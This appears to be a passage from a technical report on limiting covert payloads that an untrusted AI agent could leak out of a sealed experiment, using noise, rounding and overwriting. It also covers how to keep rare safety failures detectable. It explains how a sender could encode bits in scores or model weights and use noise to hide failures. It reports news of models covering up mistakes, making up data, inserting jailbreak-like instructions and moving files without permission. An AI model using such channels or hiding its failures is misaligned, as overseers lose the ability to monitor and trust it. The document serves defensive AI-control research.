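Results from the privacy literature can make noise look less harmful than it will be for an exporter, because record-level privacy noise shrinks quickly as a dataset grows. For a mean of n records, this noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

In *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, Shoham and Ligett (2026) measure the effect of privacy noise on medical data. In a trial of aspirin and heart attacks with about 22,000 participants, noise at ε = 1 widened the confidence interval for the relative risk by 3%. In a tuberculosis trial with 107 patients, the same noise widened the interval by 45% on average. They conclude that privacy noise does the most harm where the data were already too sparse to support a firm finding.

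Asiaee and Pal (2026), in *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families*, simulated how many records are needed before the privacy noise in an exported mean is no larger than the sampling error. It took about 100 records at ε = 5, 500 at ε = 2, 5,000 at ε = 1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.5. They also prove that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, no private method's error can shrink faster than 1/(nε), where n is the number of records.

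Payload noise, by contrast, depends on how far the sender can move the score. If re-runs limit the sender to about one standard error, the owner sets the noise as a multiple of s, and the retained share is the same at every size. If nobody can check the score, the sender can use the whole range from 0 to 100, and the noise has to stay large however many questions the model answers. The table compares the three cases for an accuracy of 80%.

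| Questions | Standard error, in points | Retained share with record-level Laplace noise, ε = 1 | Retained share with noise of 3s | Retained share with noise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 89% | 10% | 14% |
| 1,600 | 1 | 99% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 99.9% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 99.999% | 10% | 0.002% |

Shoham and Ligett's reassuring conclusion therefore does not carry over to payloads. Noise of 3s removes 90% of an experiment's information, whether the experiment is small or has a million questions. Adding questions still helps because it shrinks s. Ten times as many questions restore the precision lost to noise of 3s, and the leak per number stays the same as long as the re-runs are equally large.

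With noise fixed at 10 points, adding questions soon stops helping, because the difference between two scores has a standard error of at least 14 points however many questions there are. A significance test therefore cannot detect a difference below about 40 points with 80% power.

The effect of the noise also depends on whether it is added to a total or an average. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) gives a formula for planning advertising experiments whose reporting system adds noise to each group's total. Dividing the total by the group's size to get an average also divides the noise, which becomes negligible in a large campaign. If an exporter added noise of a fixed size to a count of correct answers, the noise in the average would shrink in the same way, and so would the protection against a sender that controls the whole count.

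### Starting from the risk or from the results

To choose the noise, an owner can first decide either how much leakage is acceptable or how reliable the results must be. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026), written at Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office, calls these approaches privacy-first and utility-first. Under the privacy-first approach, the owner turns the acceptable risk into a noise level, then checks whether the results are still worth releasing. Under the utility-first approach, the owner finds the most noise the analysis can tolerate, then decides whether the benefits of the analysis justify the remaining risk.

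The paper's worked example is a one-sided test of whether a mean is above zero. The data lie between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the test allows 1% false positives. The noise has a standard deviation of 1/(nμ), where μ sets the privacy, so a smaller μ means more noise. Detecting one record is as hard as telling from a single number whether it came from a standard bell curve or from one shifted by μ.

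The last column below gives de Fondeville's figures for the smallest μ that keeps performance within 1% of the noise-free test. The other figures come from the paper's power formula with a true mean of 0.2.

| Records | Power without noise | Power at μ = 1 | Power at μ = 0.1 | Power at μ = 0.01 | Smallest μ for a 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 78% | 43% | 2% | 1% | 7.9 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 35% | 2% | 0.28 |
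| 500 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 9% | 0.048 |

The paper describes power as virtually unaffected at μ = 1 or above for all three sample sizes. This is true for 100 and 500 records but not for 15, where power falls from 78% to 43%. The paper's own minimum of 7.9 for 15 records is also inconsistent with the claim.

The two larger samples can have both privacy and statistical power. At μ = 0.28, a snooper who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate detects a given record only 2% of the time. With 15 records, keeping the same power requires μ = 7.9, and the snooper detects the record almost every time.

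A larger sample does not reduce the noise needed to limit a payload, measured in standard errors, because the distance a score can be shifted to carry the payload is also a fixed number of standard errors. Take four scores from the two-point experiment, with m = 1. To keep 70% power, the owner can add noise of at most 0.52 standard errors, which allows 1.1 bits per score and 4.5 bits in total. Limiting the total to one bit requires noise of 1.55 standard errors, and power falls to 33%. No noise level meets both requirements with 6,300 questions per model. With about 17,000, the standard error is smaller, and the owner could add noise of 1.55 standard errors and still have 70% power.

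In a sealed experiment, it seems safer to choose the amount of noise based on the risk than on the precision the study needs, especially when the agent proposed the study. An untrusted agent could argue for whatever precision suited it.

De Fondeville advises doing the power calculation as if nobody had collected the data yet, so that it reveals nothing about the data and analysts cannot tailor their choices to results they have seen. For any unknown quantity in the calculation, De Fondeville recommends a safe, public bound, such as the maximum variance of 0.25 for yes/no data. Both recommendations suit an exporter.

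### Analysing noisy results correctly

The exporter should add noise to the estimate, and the analyst should calculate the p-value afterwards. The correct variance for the difference between two exported scores is

s₁² + s₂² + 2σ²

In the table of scores from the first section, variant A led the baseline by 4 points. Suppose the exporter adds one point of noise to each score, and the exported scores still happen to differ by 4 points. The noise raises the standard error of the difference from 1.4 points to 2.0 and the p-value from 0.003 to 0.04. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points. An analyst who did not account for the noise would report 1.3 to 6.7.

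Adding noise directly to a p-value works much worse. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, a test meant to give 5% false positives gives 7%. Variant A's p-value of 0.003 would come out below 0.05 only about two-thirds of the time, and so would a p-value of one in a million. Readers could no longer tell moderate evidence from overwhelming evidence, and they would learn nothing about the size of the effect.

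Permutation tests are another reason to avoid noisy p-values. These tests shuffle the data many times and count how often the shuffled data give a result as extreme as the real one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Joint Independence Test*, point out that a private p-value built from separately protected statistics has to divide its privacy budget among the real result and all the shuffled ones, which can require enough noise to hide a real effect. They avoid this by adding noise to the statistics but releasing only whether the test rejects the null hypothesis, so the required noise no longer grows with the number of shuffles.

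An exporter's owner can borrow the idea of releasing only a decision. An exact verdict of "significant" or "not significant" carries at most one bit. In the two-point experiment, releasing that verdict keeps the full 80% power, while releasing two scores that together carry one bit gives 51% power. But readers don't learn the size of the effect, and a sender that can push the result across the threshold can send one bit without error.

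Analysts can correct for noise only if they know its variance, so the exporter's owner should publish it. This does not weaken the defence, because the capacity formula already assumes that the receiver knows how the noise is distributed. But the owner must not calculate the noise level from the score. Since s depends only on the accuracy and the number of questions, anyone who knows the number of questions, k and the noise level can work out the accuracy. If the exporter used k = 3 and published a noise level of exactly 3.00 points on 1,600 questions, readers would know that the true accuracy was 80% or 20%, however noisy the published score was.

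*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for employment statistics on US businesses. The variance of its first method depends on confidential data, so an agency could not publish that variance exactly. Its second method builds on the first and has a variance that is safe to release. An exporter can solve the problem more easily by setting the noise from the planned number of questions, n, and the largest possible standard error, 50/√n points. At a true accuracy of 80%, this makes the noise 25% larger than necessary.

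Asiaee and Pal tested what happens when analysts ignore the added noise. Their correct method adds the noise variance to the sampling variance, as in the formula above. At ε = 1, it gave 4% false positives against a target of 5%, and it detected a small effect 48% of the time, compared with 87% without noise. When they instead generated artificial data from the noisy statistic and analysed them as if they were real, the false positive rate was 29%. Part of that increase came from generating the data, which adds a second round of sampling error and would by itself raise the rate to about 17%.

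Confidence intervals became less reliable as the artificial datasets grew. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time when there were as many artificial records as original ones, but only 14% of the time when there were fifty times as many, because the intervals narrowed around a value that the noise had already shifted. The same could happen if researchers outside a sealed experiment fed noisy scores into a simulation and treated its output as new evidence.

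Even after allowing for the noise, intervals can still be inaccurate. Asiaee and Pal's corrected intervals were accurate for simple averages. For a model of count data with 500 records and very heavy noise, they contained the true value only 77% of the time, and on real census data they did so 89% of the time on average. Averages and accuracies are the safest results to export with noise. For ratios, growth rates and other quantities that respond nonlinearly to noise, the analyst should simulate the whole process, including the noise, to check the error rates.

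If the noise scales with s, restoring the original power takes 1 + k² times as many questions. The two-point experiment would need about 12,600 questions per model at k = 1, 63,000 at k = 3 and 460,000 at k = 8.5. The smaller figures are realistic for automatically generated test questions, but not for benchmarks with only a few hundred hand-made tasks.

### Noise on e-values

Some experiments have no fixed end, because researchers keep adding runs until the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary p-values lose their guarantee if researchers check them repeatedly and stop when they see the result they want, but e-values keep theirs. An e-value is like the current value of a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis that there is no effect. If there is no effect, the bet is worth at most one dollar on average, so the chance that it reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A researcher can reject the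 hypothesis at the 5% level once the e-value reaches 20, and can combine e-values from independent experiments by multiplying them.

Adding ordinary noise to an e-value can make it invalid, because the noise can make the value negative or raise its average above one. Csillag and Mesquita (2025), in *Differentially Private E-Values*, appear to have made the first private versions that remain valid. They multiply the e-value by a random factor, which is equivalent to adding noise to its logarithm. Zero-mean Gaussian noise of variance v on the logarithm would raise the average by a factor of e^(v/2), so they shift the noise down by v/2. This shift is applied once to each e-value, so the penalty per record falls as 1/n for n records, and with enough data the private test becomes as powerful as the original.

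Kuang, Gang and Xia (2026), in *Gaussian Differentially Private e-values*, recover some of the lost power by lowering the threshold. The usual threshold of 20 works for an e-value with any distribution, but it can be lower here because the analyst knows the exact distribution of the noise. By their formula, if the noise added to the e-value's natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the threshold for a 5% test drops to about 6.3. When one record has little influence, they find that the private test can even detect more than the original test, because the original still uses the threshold of 20.

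The methods in both papers protect one record, whose influence on the logarithm of the e-value does not usually grow with the dataset. But a sender that can shift the whole estimate by a standard error has more influence on the logarithm as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose the noise added to the logarithm is k times as large as the logarithm's sampling variation. For a Gaussian test tuned to the true effect, the downward shift leaves only a share 1 − k² of the expected growth in evidence, which is nothing at k = 1. If the exporter instead adds noise of k standard errors to the estimate, and the analyst calculates the e-value from the noisy estimate and its full variance, the usual share 1/(1 + k²) of the growth remains, which is half at k = 1.

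## Checking whether rare safety events survive

The power calculations so far were for average scores, which depend on hundreds or thousands of questions. Many safety tests instead look for a failure that happens a few times in 100,000 trials, or only once. Noise that barely affects an average can change a reported count of one failure to zero.

### Why differential privacy hides single failures

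Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the output, and a rare safety failure may appear in only one record. Suppose a new model goes through 100,000 trials and switches off its own monitoring in one of them. The exporter's output then has to look almost the same as it would if that trial had gone normally.

*A statistical framework for differential privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) proved that the power of any test for a single record is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) combines this with a second limit that is tighter when ε is large. With 5% false alarms, no analysis of the exported value can detect the failure more than 5.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, 13.6% at ε = 1 or 37% at ε = 2. (The 2022 paper's table prints 82% for ε = 0.5, evidently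 a misprint for 8.2%.)

Privacy researchers usually want noise to hide small counts. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Small Count Privacy and Large Count Utility in Data Publishing*, argue that published data should give accurate answers about large groups and inaccurate ones about very small groups. Their example is a postal district with only five women aged 70, all of whom have lung cancer. An accurate count would reveal each woman's diagnosis. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and proposes releasing noisy counts of outliers instead of identifying them.

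In an AI experiment, where the records are usually test runs, record-level noise on a failure count hides failures without protecting anybody.

### Three failures in 100,000 trials

Suppose readers know that a baseline model never fails a certain test, and a new model fails it 3 times in 100,000 trials. The exporter adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the failure count. Readers who accept a 5% false alarm rate have to ignore any noisy count below 2.3/ε, because noise alone exceeds that level 5% of the time.

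At ε = 1 the threshold is 2.3 failures. If there were three failures, the noisy count exceeds the threshold unless the noise is below −0.7, so readers detect them 75% of the time. At ε = 0.1 the threshold is 23 failures, and readers detect the three failures 6.7% of the time, barely more often than they would raise a false alarm.

| Failures in the experiment | Detected at ε = 0.1 | Detected at ε = 0.5 | Detected at ε = 1 | Detected at ε = 2 |
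|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 8.2% | 14% | 37% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 22% | 75% | 99% |
| 10 | 14% | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The chance of detection depends only on the number of failures multiplied by ε. A 95% chance requires a product of about 4.6, which means 5 failures at ε = 1 or about 46 at ε = 0.1. Running more trials helps only if it produces more failures.

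These figures assume that exactly three failures occurred. A model with a true failure rate of 3 in 100,000 will sometimes fail once or not at all in an experiment of that size. Without noise, readers would see at least one failure 95% of the time. With noise at ε = 1, they would raise the alarm 61% of the time. If the baseline's count of zero is also noisy, readers' chance of detecting three failures at ε = 1 falls from 75% to 43%.

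Noise meant to block a payload can be much larger. If the exporter scales it to the largest possible standard error, as for accuracy scores, one standard error is 158 failures in 100,000 trials. At a noise ratio of 1, readers would detect three failures 5.2% of the time, and there would have to be about 520 failures for readers to detect them reliably. Using the measured standard error would be less secure, because that error is zero when the count is zero, so the exporter would add no noise and reveal the exact count.

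A better rule is to choose the highest plausible number of failures before the experiment. If the exporter reports any count above 10 as 10, the standard error is at most about 3.2 failures. Noise of that size lets readers detect three failures 24% of the time, which is an improvement but still poor for a safety test.

According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, some OpenAI models wrote instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour into summaries of their own work. OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of monitored summaries during training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% during training of GPT-6 Astra. In a sample of 1,000 summaries, those rates would give about 22 and 3 failures, respectively. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 on both counts, readers would detect this eightfold improvement only about a fifth of the time. In a sample of 100,000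 summaries, the counts would be about 2,150 and 270, and the same noise would hardly matter.

OpenAI also found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions resembling jailbreaks, and called the behaviour extremely rare. Noise at ε = 0.1 would hide a count of 27 about a third of the time.

### When a test finds no failures

A model may still fail even if testing finds no failures. Medical researchers have the same problem when none of the n patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect. They use the rule of three to set the 95% upper limit on the side effect's probability at about 3/n.

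*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact version. If an event has true probability π, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. For 100,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 100,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require this rule when a side effect did not appear in clinical trials.

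With noise, readers no longer know that the count was zero. Suppose the exporter publishes a noisy count of exactly zero, and let λ be the number of failures expected at the model's true failure rate. If N failures occurred, Laplace noise brings the published count to zero or below with probability ½e^(−εN). Averaging over the possible values of N gives

½ × e^(−λ(1 − e^(−ε)))

The upper limit is the value of λ that makes this 5%, which is 2.3/(1 − e^(−ε)).

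| Noise on the failure count | Upper limit per 100,000 trials when the published count is zero |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Laplace, ε = 1 | 3.6 |
| Laplace, ε = 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Laplace, ε = 0.1 | 24 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation of 158 failures | about 260 |

Readers who apply the rule of three to a noisy zero at ε = 0.1 would therefore understate the upper limit by a factor of eight. The limit also varies with the noise drawn. If no failures occurred, the published count at ε = 0.1 lies between −7 and 7 half of the time, which gives upper limits between 17 and 31 in 100,000.

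More trials can make up for the noise if the noise added to the count stays the same size. At ε = 0.1, about 800,000 trials would bring the limit back to 3 in 100,000. But if the noise grows with √n, as it does when the exporter sets it from the largest possible standard error, the same limit would take about 750 million trials.

The rule also assumes that someone checked properly for events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. In a sealed experiment, readers also have to ask whether the untrusted agent did the checking.

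### Does noise only hurt where the evidence was already weak?

Shoham and Ligett claim that privacy noise does the most harm where the evidence was already weak. They tested this on three medical tables, including the aspirin and tuberculosis trials. They added Laplace noise to two counts from each table and calculated the relative risk, which is the proportion in one group divided by the proportion in the other. The last four columns show the average width of the 95% confidence interval.

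| Study | Counts compared | No noise | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin and heart attacks | 104 of 11,037 and 189 of 11,034 | 0.264 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Smoking and breast cancer | 163 of 287 and 150 of 311 | 0.362 | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.435 |
| Streptomycin and tuberculosis | 51 of 55 and 38 of 52 | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.668 | 140.9 |

With event counts in the hundreds, the intervals widened by no more than 20%, even at ε = 0.5. The tuberculosis trial was much smaller, with only four deaths among the patients who received streptomycin. At ε = 0.5, the average width of its interval for relative risk rose from 0.46 to 141. The interval for the odds ratio, which also depends on the number of deaths, widened from 14 to more than 61,000.

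The figure of 141 overstates the usual effect of the noise. In a handful of the 100,000 simulated releases, the noise reduced the count of 38 survivors to 1, the minimum the method allows, and those intervals were millions wide. A typical interval at ε = 0.5 was about 1.1 wide, a little over twice the original. The published widths also match noise of scale 2/ε, which the longer version of the paper uses, rather than the stated 1/ε, so the noise at each ε was twice as large as described.

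In that longer version, *Differentially private ratio statistics*, Shoham and Ligett (2025) report that ratios are usually accurate to within 0.1 when both counts are at least 50 and ε is above 1. They also advise against adding noise directly to a ratio, because a small change in a small denominator can change the ratio a lot. An exporter should therefore release the two counts and let readers divide them.

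Their claim seems right for estimating a ratio with privacy noise, but it fails for some tests of whether an effect exists. The tuberculosis trial is an example if readers compare deaths instead of survivors. Four of 55 patients died with streptomycin and 14 of 52 without it, a relative risk of 0.27. The 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.77, so even this small trial gave good evidence that the drug saved lives. If the noise that the paper used at ε = 1 is added and happens to leave both counts unchanged, the paper's formula still widens the interval to 0.05 to 1.6, and readers can no longer tell whether the drug helped.

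The claim fails more clearly for a safety alarm. One failure in 100,000 trials is weak evidence about the failure rate, which could be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 in 100,000. But if the model should never fail in that way, one confirmed failure proves that it can. Once the exporter adds noise, the reported result no longer proves this.

Noise added to disrupt a payload, when set as a multiple of the standard error, can make even strong evidence inconclusive. Without noise, the aspirin trial shows a relative risk of 0.55, nearly five standard errors from no effect on a logarithmic scale. If the exporter added noise of three standard errors to each count, the confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 1.17, and the trial would no longer show a significant benefit.

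### Rare conditions and small populations

Mizani, Sheikh and Banerjee (2025) tested privacy noise on medical records from UK Biobank, a large research database, in *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data*. They studied 22,165 people with asthma, 2,714 of whom had an attack within a year of joining. They used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each of several conditions was associated with having an attack. They then refitted the model at different values of ε and recorded when each estimate left its original 95% confidence interval. They repeated this with four random seeds, the starting values that determine the noise.

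| Condition | Share of participants | Original odds ratio | ε at which the estimate left its original interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, breathlessness or wheezing | 71% | 2.84 | 1.1 to 1 |
| High blood pressure | 19% | 1.19 | 1.1 to 0.7 |
| Asthma attack in the previous year | 1.8% | 4.63 | 5 to 2 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.8% | 1.33 | 5 to 1.1 |

Estimates for rare conditions became unreliable at much weaker privacy settings than those for common ones. For kidney disease, this fits Shoham and Ligett's claim, since the original association was not statistically significant. But the estimate for an earlier asthma attack was also unreliable, even though such an attack was one of the strongest predictors in the study, with an interval from 3.74 to 5.73. The method adds noise to the whole model, so these values of ε would not apply to a simple count of failures.

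The noise also produced false findings. At ε = 5, an association with ethnicity that had not been significant became significant. At ε = 0.1, obesity appeared to protect against attacks, with an odds ratio of 0.63 and an interval of 0.57 to 0.70. That interval is so narrow that it appears not to include the added noise, the same mistake that produced false positives for average scores. Mizani and colleagues warn that researchers could choose whichever seed gives the result they want, and suggest fixing the seed in advance or averaging over several. An exporter should do neither, because a receiver who knows the seed can subtract the noise, and each extra release leaks more information.

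Noise in census data can also bias results for small groups. *Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping* (Li, Coull and colleagues, 2022) examined deaths before age 65 in small areas of Massachusetts. A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the population, and the Census Bureau planned to add noise to its population figures. The study compared figures from three trial versions of the bureau's method with the original 2010 figures.

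The 2019 and 2020 versions used ε = 4 for the population tables and tended to understate small Black populations, which made their death rates look too high. In simulations, the standardised death ratio for Black populations (deaths divided by the number expected from the population's size and ages) was too high by an average of 0.13 with the 2019 version and 0.09 with the 2020 version. The ratios for white populations, which were usually larger, had almost no average bias. The 2022 version reduced the bias for Black populations to 0.02, but it raised ε to about 21. At that setting, changing one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of more than a billion, so the better accuracy came largely from greatly weakening the formal privacy guarantee.

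Statewide comparisons survived in all three versions. In the real data, the estimated gap between Black and white death rates hardly changed, even with the earlier methods. Similarly, an exporter can expect a total over many experiments to stay useful even if the noise makes each experiment's count useless.

Part of the census bias came from processing after the noise was added. The 2019 and 2020 versions used the same ε and differed only in how they turned noisy figures into non-negative whole numbers, yet the 2020 version had less bias. An exporter that publishes negative failure counts as zero would also create bias. At ε = 0.1, an experiment with no failures would show five on average, and 100 such experiments would show about 500 in total. The exporter should publish the negative numbers so that the errors cancel when readers add up the counts.

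### How noise helps a sender hide failures

A dishonest sender may want to hide its failures, and noise makes that easier. Ünsal and Önen describe attackers who alter data protected by differential privacy and rely on the noise to stay undetected. *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism* (2022) also considers attackers who know how the privacy mechanism works and use it to avoid detection. *A Statistical Threshold for Adversarial Classification in Laplace Mechanisms* (2021) considers a case where many parties contribute numbers to a noisy total and one of them may have tampered with its own.

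Suppose an agent's model fails 10 times in 100,000 trials and the agent reports zero failures. Without noise, outsiders who repeat the experiment and also find 10 failures have good reason to suspect the agent, because if both experiments had the same failure rate, the chance that all 10 failures would fall in the second is about 1 in 1,000. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, an honest count of 10 would come out at zero or below 18% of the time, so outsiders would have little reason to suspect the agent.

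To catch such a sender, the exporter can keep a record of every number it receives before adding noise. A trusted auditor inside the sealed environment can then compare the record with the stored results of each trial. This works only if the agent cannot alter those results.

### Alarms, trusted counts and review inside

An exporter's owner can often keep rare events detectable by releasing less detail. The simplest option is a yes/no alarm, such as "at least one failure occurred". An exact alarm carries at most one bit of information, and it detects even a single failure every time if the underlying count is accurate.

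Adding noise to the count is much less efficient. If the sender can report any number from 0 to 10, an exact count carries up to 3.5 bits. Limiting the count to one bit requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4 failures. At a 5% false-alarm rate, readers would then detect a single failure 11% of the time and three failures 34% of the time.

| What leaves the experiment | Most bits it can carry | Chance of detecting one failure | False alarms |
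|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count from 0 to 10 | 3.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Same count with Gaussian noise of 2.4 | 1 | 11% | 5% |
| Exact alarm | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Alarm that gives the wrong answer 11% of the time | 0.5 | 89% | 11% |

The exact alarm does not satisfy differential privacy for individual records. *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) proves that a private yes/no answer that depends on one record must be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε), either when the record is present or when it is absent. At ε = 1, that is 27%. The paper proposes protecting only records that are normal or nearly normal, which allows accurate answers about extreme ones. If the records in an AI experiment contain nothing confidential, the owner can give up record-level privacy altogether.

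The owner must fix the alarm's threshold before the experiment. If the sender could choose the threshold afterwards, the sender could control whether the alarm is raised without changing any results. A threshold of one failure suits behaviour that should never happen. Other failures have a normal background rate and need a higher threshold. If readers expect about 10 failures, an alarm at 16 or more has about a 5% chance of being false and an 84% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate.

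At one bit per alarm, an exporter that reports weekly could send 52 bits in a year. If the owner stops the project at the first alarm, only 53 outcomes are possible, a first alarm in any of the 52 weeks or no alarm, so the year's reports carry at most 5.7 bits. Stopping also gives the sender a reason not to misuse the channel, because it can signal only by ending its own project. But a false alarm would also end the project, which harms the owner.

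An alarm is useless as a safety check if the untrusted agent supplies the count of failures. As with accuracy scores, a trusted program should test the model and count the failures after the agent has handed it over. The agent can then send a payload only by training the model to fail at a particular rate, and the observed count will vary by chance. If the agent can set the expected number of failures anywhere from 0 to 10, the exact count carries roughly 1.3 bits, compared with 3.5 bits if the agent writes the number itself. An alarm based on the trusted count carries at most one bit. The trusted program needs a reliable way to recognise a failure, which is difficult for behaviour such as deception.

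The third option is for trusted reviewers to examine the failures inside the sealed environment. Mizani and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for medical research, in which approved researchers work with exact records in a secure environment and add noise only to results meant for the public. If the reviewers release only a decision to continue or stop, it carries at most one bit of information.

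Reviewers can also learn what happened, which a count does not show. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026 in which models covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. Whether such an incident is serious depends on its details. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, far more than a small group of people could read closely. Reviewers who read the agent's output could also receive a payload, so the one-bit limit holds only if they pass on nothing else they have read.

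## Choosing rounding or overwriting instead, and keeping noise from being undone

Instead of adding noise, an exporter can blur a number by rounding it or by overwriting its last digits with digits unrelated to the payload. Neither method needs random numbers, which is an advantage because random noise can fail in ways that the capacity formula does not cover.

### Rounding compared with noise

If true scores can fall anywhere between two steps, rounding to steps of width w produces a typical error of w/√12. Rounding to steps of 3.5 points therefore reduces accuracy about as much as adding noise with a standard deviation of one point. A score from 0 to 100 then has 30 possible values and can carry at most log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, close to the 4.7-bit limit for one-point noise.

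Noise works better than rounding when checks confine the sender to small shifts. An honest score sometimes lies so close to halfway between two steps that a tiny shift decides which way it rounds. If the sender can move a score by 0.125 points either way, a halfway mark falls within that 0.25-point range 0.25/3.5, or 7%, of the time. The sender can then choose between two published values, and the receiver can read the choice without error. The receiver cannot tell which scores offered a choice, but a suitable code solves that problem, much as in Costa's theorem. The capacity with rounding is 0.07 bits per score, over six times as much as with noise.

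| What the check allows | Noise of 1 point | Rounding to steps of 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Any score from 0 to 100 | 4.7 bits | 4.9 bits |
| Two points either way | 0.98 bits | 1.08 bits |
| 0.125 points either way | 0.011 bits | 0.071 bits |

Rounding leaks about as much as uniform noise of the same width, so it also needs very wide steps to keep the leak small. Suppose the sender can move a score by two points either way and the leak is limited to 0.01 bits. Gaussian noise of 17 points is enough, but the rounding formula gives steps of 400 points, which would erase the score.

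Rounding also distorts comparisons. In the table of scores from the first section, rounding to steps of 3.5 points turns the baseline, variant B and variant C all into 80.5% and leaves variant A at 84%, so variant B's lead of 1.5 points disappears. A sender can also sometimes move a published score by 3.5 points by altering just two answers out of 1,600.

Rounding's main advantage is that it gives the same answer every time. A receiver who sees the rounded baseline in 100 reports learns no more than from one. But honest readers cannot average the error away either, whereas noise with a mean of zero cancels over many results. Rounding errors partly cancel when the results vary. With a sampling error of one point, the average of many rounded scores for the same model lies within about 0.2 points of the truth. If the sampling error is much smaller than the rounding step, every score may round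 to the same value, and the average can be wrong by up to 1.75 points.

### Overwriting the low-order bits of model weights

In *GrayShield*, Foundjem and colleagues compared noise, rounding and overwriting as ways to remove payloads from model weights. They hid two real pieces of malware, a 134-kilobyte script and a program of about 9 megabytes, in two text models and two image models. Each weight has 32 bits, of which 23 hold its digits, and the main tests put the payload in the lowest 19 of those 23. Before any defence, a receiver could read nearly every payload bit correctly. Guessing gets half of them right, so a defence that lowers recovery by 50 percentage points leaves the receiver doing no better than chance.

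| Defence | Fall in payload bits recovered, in points | Loss of model accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting with a varying pattern | 49.7 ± 0.5 | −0.10 |
| Overwriting with one fixed pattern | 50.0 ± 2.6 | 0.09 |
| Rounding each weight to 8 bits | 49.9 ± 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Further training on clean examples | 45.3 ± 1.1 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise | 31.5 ± 15.1 | −0.02 |
| Altering selected weights | 10.0 ± 1.5 | 0.05 |
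| Flipping random bits | 2.7 ± 3.7 | 0.01 |

The reported average understates the effect of Gaussian noise because it includes control runs with no noise. A second set of runs without that control gave a fall of 38 points, with a spread of 6. Even the heaviest noise tested was weak. Its standard deviation was 0.0001, while the lowest 19 bits of a weight of 0.04 cover a range of about 0.002. An exporter would not expect noise twenty times narrower than the sender's range to stop a payload. The experiment therefore shows that light noise fails, but not how well heavier noise would work.

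It also shows that the receiver still read 62% to 69% of the payload bits correctly after light noise was added. By the formula for the careless clerk, each hidden bit then carries 0.04 to 0.1 bits, or more if the errors are concentrated in some positions. BERT-base, one of the text models, has about 85 million weights in the layers used, and each weight holds 19 hidden bits. A good enough code could therefore get 8 to 20 megabytes through, roughly one to two times the size of the larger payload. The codes that Foundjem and colleagues tried, such as repeating every bit five times, did not come near this limit.

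Overwriting provably removes a payload if the defender replaces every bit that holds it and chooses the new bits independently of it. The mutual information between the payload and the output is then zero, so no coding scheme can recover the payload. The new pattern does not have to be secret. The proof covers only the overwritten bits, so a payload in the higher bits or in the file's other contents survives. Rounding to 8 bits has no such proof, and the paper estimates that a sender could hide up to two bits in each 8-bit weight.

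Overwriting has fewer uses for experimental results than for model weights. Nobody reads the last digits of a weight, but a score has only three or four digits and readers want most of them. If the sender can report any score from 79.88% to 80.13% and the exporter overwrites everything after the decimal point, the sender still decides whether the whole number is 79 or 80. Overwriting or deleting works well for digits with no scientific meaning, such as the tenth decimal place of a training loss.

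### Random delays in older operating systems

Computer security researchers were adding noise to covert channels in the early 1990s, and two of their designs, both for timing channels, include estimates of leakage and overhead. The bus-contention channel arises when several processors share one connection to memory. A program with secrets either floods that connection with requests or leaves it idle, and a program on another processor detects whether its own requests slow down. The channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second.

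*On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* (Gray, 1993) compared two defences. The existing one, Wei-Ming Hu's "fuzzy time", took accurate clocks away from every program. The operating system held back anything that could serve as a clock and delivered it at random moments, about 20 milliseconds apart on average. Gray's own proposal, probabilistic partitioning, kept the clocks and randomised access to the shared bus instead. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit decided whether the processors competed for the bus as usual or used fixed time slots, during which nothing leaks.

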